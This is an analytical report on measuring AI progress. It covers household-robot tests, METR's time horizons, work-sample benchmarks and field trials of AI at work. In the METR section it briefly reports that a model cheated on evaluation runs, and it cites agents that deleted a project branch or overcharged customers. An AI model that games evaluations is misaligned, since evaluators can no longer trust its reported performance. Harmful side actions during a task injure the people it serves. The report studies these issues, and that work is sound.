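| Find the kitchen and the supplies | HomeBody searched one unfamiliar kitchen | Researchers' demonstration |
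| Use an unfamiliar coffee maker | Memo used an espresso machine, which may have been familiar | Company demonstration |
| Carry the cup to another room | Figure's robots moved around 30 unfamiliar homes, without hot drinks | Company trial |
| Cope with a wrong door, a pet or missing equipment | No reported trial | None |

The third stage may be the biggest obstacle. Rivière and Denain found that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use, and that robots had done both in new homes. Adapting to unfamiliar appliances remained an open problem even for these tasks.

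Memory is another weak point. WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* quotes Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, who says many robot models are good over short periods but have little effective memory. A robot carrying a plate out of the dining room needs to remember where the dishwasher is when the dishwasher is out of sight. HomeBody compensates for this by building a digital copy of the room. Hendrycks and colleagues might call that a contortion, but the robot would still bring the householder the tablets.

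Human help is harder to judge from a video. 1X is taking orders for a home robot named NEO, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* says that owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. The coffee test forbids physical help, but its rules don't mention remote control because few people were worried about it in 2009. A tester today would have to forbid it explicitly.

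There is still no independent trial in which outsiders choose the homes, set the chores and publish every attempt. Rivière and Denain are outsiders, but they assessed what others had published. Some companies have taken robots to paying customers or are about to. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on one that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. Customers' complaints might eventually provide independent evidence, but they would be hard to turn into a success rate. In December, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still treated folding a single towel as news.

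### A few hours of somebody's job

Nilsson's list includes assembling machines and packing goods, and robots now do parts of both commercially. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot spent ten months in 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, behind extra safety barriers. Warehouses regularly use robots to pick and pack objects of many shapes. Rivière and Denain attribute this to the tasks being simple and to companies being able to arrange the buildings around the robots.

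None of these machines does a whole job as a person would. The BMW robot worked at one station, and somebody else would have had to deal with a mislabelled part or a sick colleague. The AI agents that run the Stockholm café and the San Francisco shop cover more of a manager's work, but human staff do everything physical. AI systems also do a growing share of office tasks, which people have found easier to turn into tests.

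Slashdot's *AI Can Technically Perform 12% of US Labor Market's Wage Value* describes a simulation by researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They matched the skills of 151 million American workers against more than 13,000 AI tools and concluded that AI could technically do tasks worth 11.7% of all wages. The visible disruption, mostly in technology jobs, came to 2.2%.

This is close to Nilsson's idea of measuring progress by the share of jobs machines can do, but it counts tasks rather than whole jobs. If AI could do 12% of the work in every job, the researchers would report 12% and Nilsson would report zero. The simulation compares descriptions of skills with descriptions of tools, so a tool that fits the description may still do the work badly.

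### Mazes, blocks and simulated kitchens

In the 2000s, researchers designed the cognitive decathlon, a set of embodied laboratory tests, for an American military research programme. A robot or a simulated body would have attempted tasks that people could also do, such as searching a room, copying a movement and learning the names of objects. The programme ended before any machine took the full set, so there are no scores to compare.

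Animal-AI is a simulated arena with food, walls and ramps, and its tasks come from experiments on animals. In one task, food rolls behind a wall and the player has to go round the wall to get it. Children aged 6 to 10 and the best programs from a 2019 contest did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at remembering hidden objects. Language models tested in 2024 also did worse than children. Those models are now very old, so the results don't show how today's models would do.

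Household benchmarks come closer to the coffee test. BEHAVIOR simulates everyday chores in a home, and its 2025 contest used 50 of them. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Figure's robot scored 56% without partial credit, but it attempted only three chores and had trained for each of them. Both results suggest that the difficulty is handling a wide range of chores.

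For the newest language models, the best evidence comes from tabletop tests. Berliner Zeitung describes trials by RoboCurve, a nonprofit, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. On a trickier task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20. The gap between Astra's results on the two tasks is far too big to be luck, even with so few attempts. Astra also does well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These results fit the view that working out what to do is no longer the main thing holding robots back.

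### Early readings from late tests

Jilk's objection about hindsight applies when a machine passes a real-world test, but not when it fails by a measurable margin. Goertzel, who proposed some of these tests, saw a similar difficulty in 2008. He thought it wasn't so hard to tell when someone had achieved human-level AGI, but much harder to judge partial progress towards it.

A pass-or-fail task is especially bad at showing progress because small errors multiply. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and has the same chance of success with each one. If that chance is 70%, it will clear the whole room less than 1% of the time. At 84% it will clear the room 9% of the time, and at 96% it will do so 56% of the time. Figure's experiment had success rates of 84% and 96%, although those were averages over three different chores. The robot would seem to go from hopeless to useful in one leap if we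 looked only at whole rooms, but counting toys would show the earlier progress.

Testers can therefore measure progress earlier, without changing the task, by recording how far each attempt got. In the coffee test, they could send each robot to 100 homes and give it a point for each stage it completed. A robot that made the coffee but spilled it while leaving the kitchen would then score higher than one that never found the kitchen, even if both failed in every home. Adams and colleagues suggested something similar for a whole set of tests. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of their list of human abilities, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% they would be almost there. Adams and colleagues admitted that this was only a rough, qualitative guide.

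Rivière and Denain's review already provides another graded measure. They place each task in one of five stages, from early research to "production deployment". Furniture assembly, parcel sorting and warehouse picking are each at a different stage. If they repeated the review every year, a government could track each task's progress.

Even a graded test gives early warning only of the ability it measures. Nilsson's measure, the share of jobs machines can do, would be a good early sign of machines replacing workers but a poor one of machines thinking as well as people, because so many jobs need hands. An AI could match a typical adult at every mental task and still score below 64% on his 22 sample jobs until someone built it a better body. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American, the common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical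 world when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.

The robots may also take longer than people hope. In Foresight Institute's *AI*, a writer guessed in about 2010 that robots would be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that. The first half of this forecast was somewhat optimistic for homes, and CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that experts expected wider adoption to take years. If machines reach human-level thinking before robots become skilful, the coffee test will register that progress late.

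## Can paid work be turned into a laboratory test?

Nilsson wanted machines to be tested by doing people's jobs, which could take months or years. Work-sample tests are quicker because they use only pieces of paid work. Testers usually compare the AI system's work with a professional's, which is a higher standard than the work of a typical adult.

### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit whose time horizons Ho and colleagues tried to predict, measures systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

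METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a certain kind of file from four file names takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a financial program 30 times faster takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

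METR then runs a model on every task several times and records each run as a success or a failure. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which the curve crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon. The formula for the curve is:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

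Here "horizon" means the 50% horizon, and σ is the same function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. If a task is as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each time the task's length doubles, the difference falls by one.

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing a 289-minute task and an 80% chance of completing a 27-minute task. The longer task is 3.42 doublings longer than the shorter one. Since σ(0) is 50% and σ(1.39) is about 80%, the slope is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(−0.41 × 0.73), or about 43%.

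Opus 4.5's curve has a shallow slope. If the curve holds at the extremes, the model would fail one in 20 tasks that take a person two minutes, but complete more than one in five that take a 40-hour week. The models in the original study had steeper curves. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Opus 4.5's is almost 11 times shorter. Some of the difference may be noise. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that, on 11 of 12 measures, giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's separate slopes.

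A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The model's success rate on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would probably learn more from knowing which of these groups a task belongs to than from knowing the horizon.

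### The top of the scale

In the original study, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, but recent growth now looked faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling roughly every three and a half months), compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of computing spending.

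The highest reading on METR's chart is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, reports it as at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. The margin is so wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so each one changes the model's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. For even longer tasks, the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape, and there are hardly any results to check that.

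METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By August it had added no newer model to the chart. It measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol separately, and the result depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task set as "nearly saturated" and called for longer tasks.

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but people have to do them first. The original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts. If four people each attempted one month-long task, at 167 working hours apiece, that task alone would take 668 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If we start from 16 hours in spring 2026, a month is only 3.4 doublings away, which would take about a year at the recent pace and nearly two years at the original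 one, but the existing tasks can't be used to check any of these projections.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian used the models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that with how long the task took people. Over most of the range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose. A model that could do 3-minute tasks was therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the rise from 3 minutes to 30 could easily have looked like a bigger advance than it was.

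### Sixteen hours for whom?

The people METR times are skilled, with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are slow because they are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix some issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held for the longest tasks, a maintainer would need between one and three hours for work that takes a contractor 16. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a long horizon is better evidence that a machine can replace a freelancer than that it can replace an experienced employee.

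METR also leaves failed attempts out of its human completion times, much as ARC Prize leaves out players who got stuck. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Some of the others may have failed because people lost patience, not because they were unable to do the task. Still, a model that succeeds half the time on such tasks is not obviously doing worse than the people who tried them.

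The biggest limitation is probably the subject matter of the tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer, though often with less robust data. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon 100 times shorter in another area, and be unreliable there at tasks that take a person more than about 10 minutes.

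### Deliverables and whole projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In late 2025 the best models were "approaching industry experts" in quality, and performance was improving roughly linearly.

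*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published the same autumn by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, with a far less encouraging result. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, and the testers kept 240 of the 550 they collected. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and about $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At launch, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

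Scores on both tests have risen since then. Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, about one project in six. The newest GDPval figures come from Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers. Its *APEX Benchmarks* reported in November 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks. On a version extended with 132 of Mercor's own tasks, the same model scored 75.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 76.4%. Scores may be lower on the extended version because the new tasks are harder, or because models saw some of the public ones in training.

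In both tests, graders compared the AI's work with a professional's, so the gap between their results at launch probably came mostly from the kind of work involved. Language models are good at reports, but freelance projects often require video, sound, 3D models or architectural drawings. Scale AI found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early, in 35.7%. In some projects, a house's design changed from one view to the next. A project with many parts also gives the system many chances to fail. Scale AI also limited spending to $30 per project, which may have held some agents back.

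The newer GDPval scores may also come from more lenient marking. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes how a language model marks another of the company's tests, APEX-1, by checking each answer against an expert's criteria one at a time. If Mercor marks GDPval in a similar way, a score of 88% could include many deliverables that were mostly right but that no client would accept. The score would then not be comparable with the blind judgments from 2025.

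One model's scores can also vary widely across work-sample tests, as Mercor's November 2026 results for Gemini 4 Argon show:

| Test | Kind of work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Deliverables from 44 occupations | 85.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | 82.4% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting with the usual software | 71.5% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support under about 700 policy documents | 58.1% |
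| Physical-Engineering's Last Exam | Engineering projects | 40.6% |
| Harvey LAB | Legal memos and contract edits | 27.4% |

Both APEX-Agents and Harvey LAB include legal work, so the subject alone can't explain a difference of 55 points.

We also need to know how people would score. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified, well-defined versions of tasks from its accounting test. They averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts at four of the tasks. Each attempt took it less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. The study is small and Mercor has an interest in selling such comparisons, but the accountants' average shows that a machine can score well below 100% and still do better than junior professionals.

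The Remote Labor Index compares AI with work that had already satisfied a client and passed the testers' quality check. A second freelancer with the same brief would surely fail to match that work some of the time, and we don't know how often. If that freelancer matched it 60% of the time, an AI score of 15.8% would be about a quarter of the human level rather than a sixth.

### Passing the checks and being fit to use

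Human graders are slow and expensive, so most programming tests use automatic scoring. A program runs the submitted code and checks that it does what it should. But working code can still be unfit to use, for example because nobody else can read it or because it ignores the project's conventions.

METR found that agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding for SWE-bench, a popular test that uses real problems from open-source software. Half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks were ones that the software's maintainers would not have added to the project.

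This could greatly shorten a model's time horizon. Suppose a reviewer would accept two-thirds of the work by Claude Opus 4.5 that passes the automatic checks, whatever the length of the task. To produce usable work half the time, the model would have to pass the checks 75% of the time. On the curve above, it does that only for tasks of up to about 45 minutes, so its time horizon would fall from 289 minutes to about 45. If the reviewer accepted only half of the work that passes, the model would not reach 50% at any length.

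Some testers now try to score what a reviewer would care about. Open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in FrontierCode, a test from the AI company Cognition. The grading covers whether a change is correct, well tested, limited to what was necessary and consistent with the project's conventions. On Mercor's list, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on FrontierCode and 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems. We can't attribute the whole gap to scoring, because the FrontierCode tasks may also be harder and the model used a lower reasoning setting for them. But a manager who saw only the 98.2% would probably greatly underestimate how much reviewing and repair the software team would have to do.

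An automatic score could still be a good guide to the trend if reviewers always accepted the same share of passing work. But that share could fall, because developers can train a model on millions of automatic checks, whereas a maintainer's opinion takes time and money to get. The score could then rise faster than the usefulness of the work. Trials with working developers measure usefulness more directly but take much longer.

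### What a tidy task leaves out

To make a task testable, someone has to write down what is wanted. In most jobs, finding that out is part of the work. A client who asks for a "fresher" logo may not know what they mean by it until they see the designer's third attempt. Mona had to find out what was wanted at the Stockholm café, whereas METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success.

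Tests built from paid work also leave out most colleagues, and they leave out customers unless a tester simulates them. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires direct contact with the client, so an agent can't ask the client questions and the client can't change the brief halfway through. It also excludes projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's ranking in search engines. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

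Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources and surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the trend as a warning. But no task scored above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so the result is little evidence of how models do on really messy work.

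The consequences of mistakes are perhaps the hardest part of paid work to reproduce in a laboratory test. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that makes a small typing error and one that deletes a branch of the project (a working copy of its code) are both scored as failing the task. They also cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. In a test, such an error loses the agent one mark, and nobody loses money. An employer might prefer an agent that completes 70% of its tasks and fails harmlessly on the rest to one that completes 90% but occasionally empties an account.

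Turning paid work into an isolated task can also make a system look worse than it would in an office. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when given more context, and a company's files and old emails contain plenty of it. Having worked on a project helps people for the same reason, as METR's maintainers showed. A low score on an isolated task could therefore partly reflect missing information that an employer could supply.

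Newer tests include some features of real work that earlier ones left out. In τ³-Banking, an agent handles customer-support cases such as disputed payments and is graded on how the bank's simulated records changed. In RedlineBench, models negotiate contracts over four alternating turns, and the best score on Mercor's list is 49.5%. These features make the tests more realistic, but the designers still decide how the customers behave, as in *StoreBench*.

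### 208 occupations out of 923

Together, these tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with a US government database that divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. By that rule, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, across 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

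Coverage was very uneven. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Six of the 22 job families had no coverage.

Mercor sells the kind of data needed to fill these gaps, so it would benefit from filling them. It also acknowledges that it lowered the totals by limiting the number of benchmarks for each family of jobs and leaving out those on which the best models already score near the top. The 29 benchmarks are only a starting list, so the true coverage must be higher. No test on a screen could cover the many hours people spend on physical work.

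*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports on a study that found a much higher figure than Mercor's 5%. The study compared more than 10,000 examples from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a list of computer-based work activities. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the activities, and GDPval alone covered 47.8%. The study left out physical work, which must explain much of the difference, and its rule for counting a match probably explains some of the rest. But both studies found the same imbalance. The second study's own page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, states that agent benchmarks focus on programming although 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

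Someone who wants a warning needs to know which jobs have no test. Mercor found that its 29 benchmarks heavily covered the lawyers' tasks that AI could affect, but barely covered the tasks of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed. A model could therefore become able to do most of a court clerk's job without any of those benchmarks showing it.

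## Do laboratory scores predict results in the field?

Psychologists can say how well a test predicts job performance because they have both test scores and performance ratings for tens of thousands of employees. The equivalent for AI would be a list of models with their laboratory scores and their results in real use. Few researchers collect both. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers on evaluating AI agents. Of these, 83% covered technical performance and 30% covered the people involved, but only 15% covered both.

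Some good field studies exist, but most cover only one generation of models or have results that can't be separated by generation. They let us compare a score with an outcome, but there are too few to calculate a correlation.

A model may score high on a laboratory test but achieve little in the field for three reasons. It may lack an ability that its score suggested it had, people may use it badly, or something else in the work, such as a shortage of reviewers, may limit the gain even when the model and its users do well. Only the first reason counts against the test as a measure of cognition. If a firm never gives an excellent accountant access to its accounts, her poor results don't mean that the accountancy exam was a bad test.

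### Nineteen per cent slower

The best-known field trial of AI at work took place in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which would take a few hours or less, and the experimenters decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

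Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (margin of error 2% to 39%), so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had forecast that such a task would take 76 minutes with AI, and after the trial they still believed it had taken only 80. Experts in economics and machine learning who read a detailed description of the trial forecast about 61 and 62 minutes, respectively.

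Laboratory results at the time were more encouraging. The best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help, according to METR (2026), the organisation that ran the trial. Becker and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments in which AI made developers 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks. In the experiment that found the 56% gain, developers wrote a very basic web server, the sort of exercise that probably appears many times in a model's training data.

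Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they warn that this part of their analysis is speculative. Two concern the AI's abilities. It was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it performed poorly on large, complicated projects. A third is that developers were too optimistic about the AI, which presumably led them to use it on tasks they could have done faster themselves. The other two are that the developers knew their projects well and that much of this knowledge wasn't written down for a model to read.

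The developers' expertise makes this a very demanding comparison. METR's earlier experiment with contractors suggested that people who maintain software fix it far faster than outsiders do, so a model could be as good as a contractor and still slow a maintainer down. The slowdown also doesn't show that the models fell short of a typical adult. Most adults can't program, and one making suggestions to these developers as they worked would probably have slowed them down by much more than 19%.

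A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore compatible with a 19% slowdown in the trial. The score measures how often a model can solve problems by itself, while the trial measured how much it helps people who are already very good at solving them. An employer who used the score to predict the trial's result would have been badly wrong, mostly because the two measure different things.

### Too popular to test

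METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour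 instead of the original $150, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

These problems probably hid some of the benefit, and METR thinks the true time saving was likely larger. If so, the models' gains in the laboratory did carry over to the work of experts who had previously been faster without them. But this conclusion relies on METR's judgment, because the trial couldn't measure the full benefit. Measuring it will probably get harder as models improve, since the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it for an experiment.

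### Would a maintainer accept it?

Testing a model without users is one way to find out whether a gap comes from the model or its users. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 fixes that models had written on their own for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix.

METR also slipped in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR treated 68% as the human level and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

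Even on this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their fixes than when the fixes were scored automatically. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem, and others solved it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The automatic score tracked progress better than it tracked the level of performance, but not perfectly. Both the automatic score and the share of acceptable fixes rose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the automatic score rose while the share of acceptable fixes hardly changed, because maintainers rejected most of the newly passing fixes for poor code quality. Over the whole period, the share of acceptable fixes rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic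 score. METR calls this only weak evidence, because the difference shrinks and could easily be chance if one counts only the models that were the best when they came out.

This looks like the clearest case of a model lacking an ability that its score implied. METR is rightly more cautious, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually read the reviewer's comments and try again. A model that ignores a project's conventions may be unable to follow them, or it may only need to be told that they matter. Researchers could find out which by giving the model the reviewer's comments and a second attempt. If the second version is acceptable, the model had the ability, and the gap came from how the experiment used it.

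### More code, few more releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year. He wanted to measure output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

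Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also got longer, so people weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But other changes at the company over the same period might also have raised output. To account for this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same month. Their main estimate from this method is 1.46 times.

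Even that is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the keenest may have been about to speed up anyway. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18% for the gain, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

These results conflict less with the 19% slowdown than they appear to. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown among developers working on old, large projects, where AI seems to help least.

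The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but reversals are a crude measure of quality.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines later stages of software development. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who might also be using AI undetected, though it is less reliable than assigning AI use at random.

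| Stage of the work | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for people to use) | 30% |

Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't rise in any of the four.

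Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by saying that people still have to do part of the work at each stage, and that AI's output is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. We can see what that implies from a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, both of which are assumptions made for illustration:

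output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. An unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26, because the people reviewing and releasing the software are no faster than before. A model with a perfect score on every programming test would therefore add at most 26% to what the company ships, and that small gain would not be evidence against the tests.

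Part of what looks like a limit in the surrounding work could be an ability the models lack. Reviewing may be a bottleneck partly because AI-written code needs careful checking, and code from a model as reliable as the best human developers would need less checking. Demirer and colleagues also can't tell whether people ignore the new apps because the apps are poor or because discovering them takes time.

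Neither study measured how much a higher benchmark score adds to output. He and colleagues looked for jumps after the release of three new Claude models, but they found an equally large jump after an invented release date in August 2025, before any of the three had come out. Everyone at the company was using AI more each month, so they could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of rising use. In the much larger GitHub sample, Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches. This is some evidence that better models lead to more code, but the link to releases is much weaker.

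### Virology answers and laboratory work

In biology, models have outperformed experts on written tests for some time, and governments worry that these models could help untrained people do dangerous work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model answered 52% of the text-only questions correctly, tying for third among 13 models. The report gives a reference score of 21.1% for human experts. The full test also includes questions with images, which the 52% score does not cover.

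Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that sort of knowledge helps beginners in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half access to the best models of summer 2025, chosen partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, with safety filters off. The other half could use the internet but not AI. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

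Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were too few successes for this to prove that the written tests are misleading. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, and its true success rate could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high.

Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, a ratio of 2.25. They were clearly too optimistic about how many beginners would finish, but they may have been right about the ratio, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against an effect of that size.

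The results for separate tasks and steps were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task like these about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

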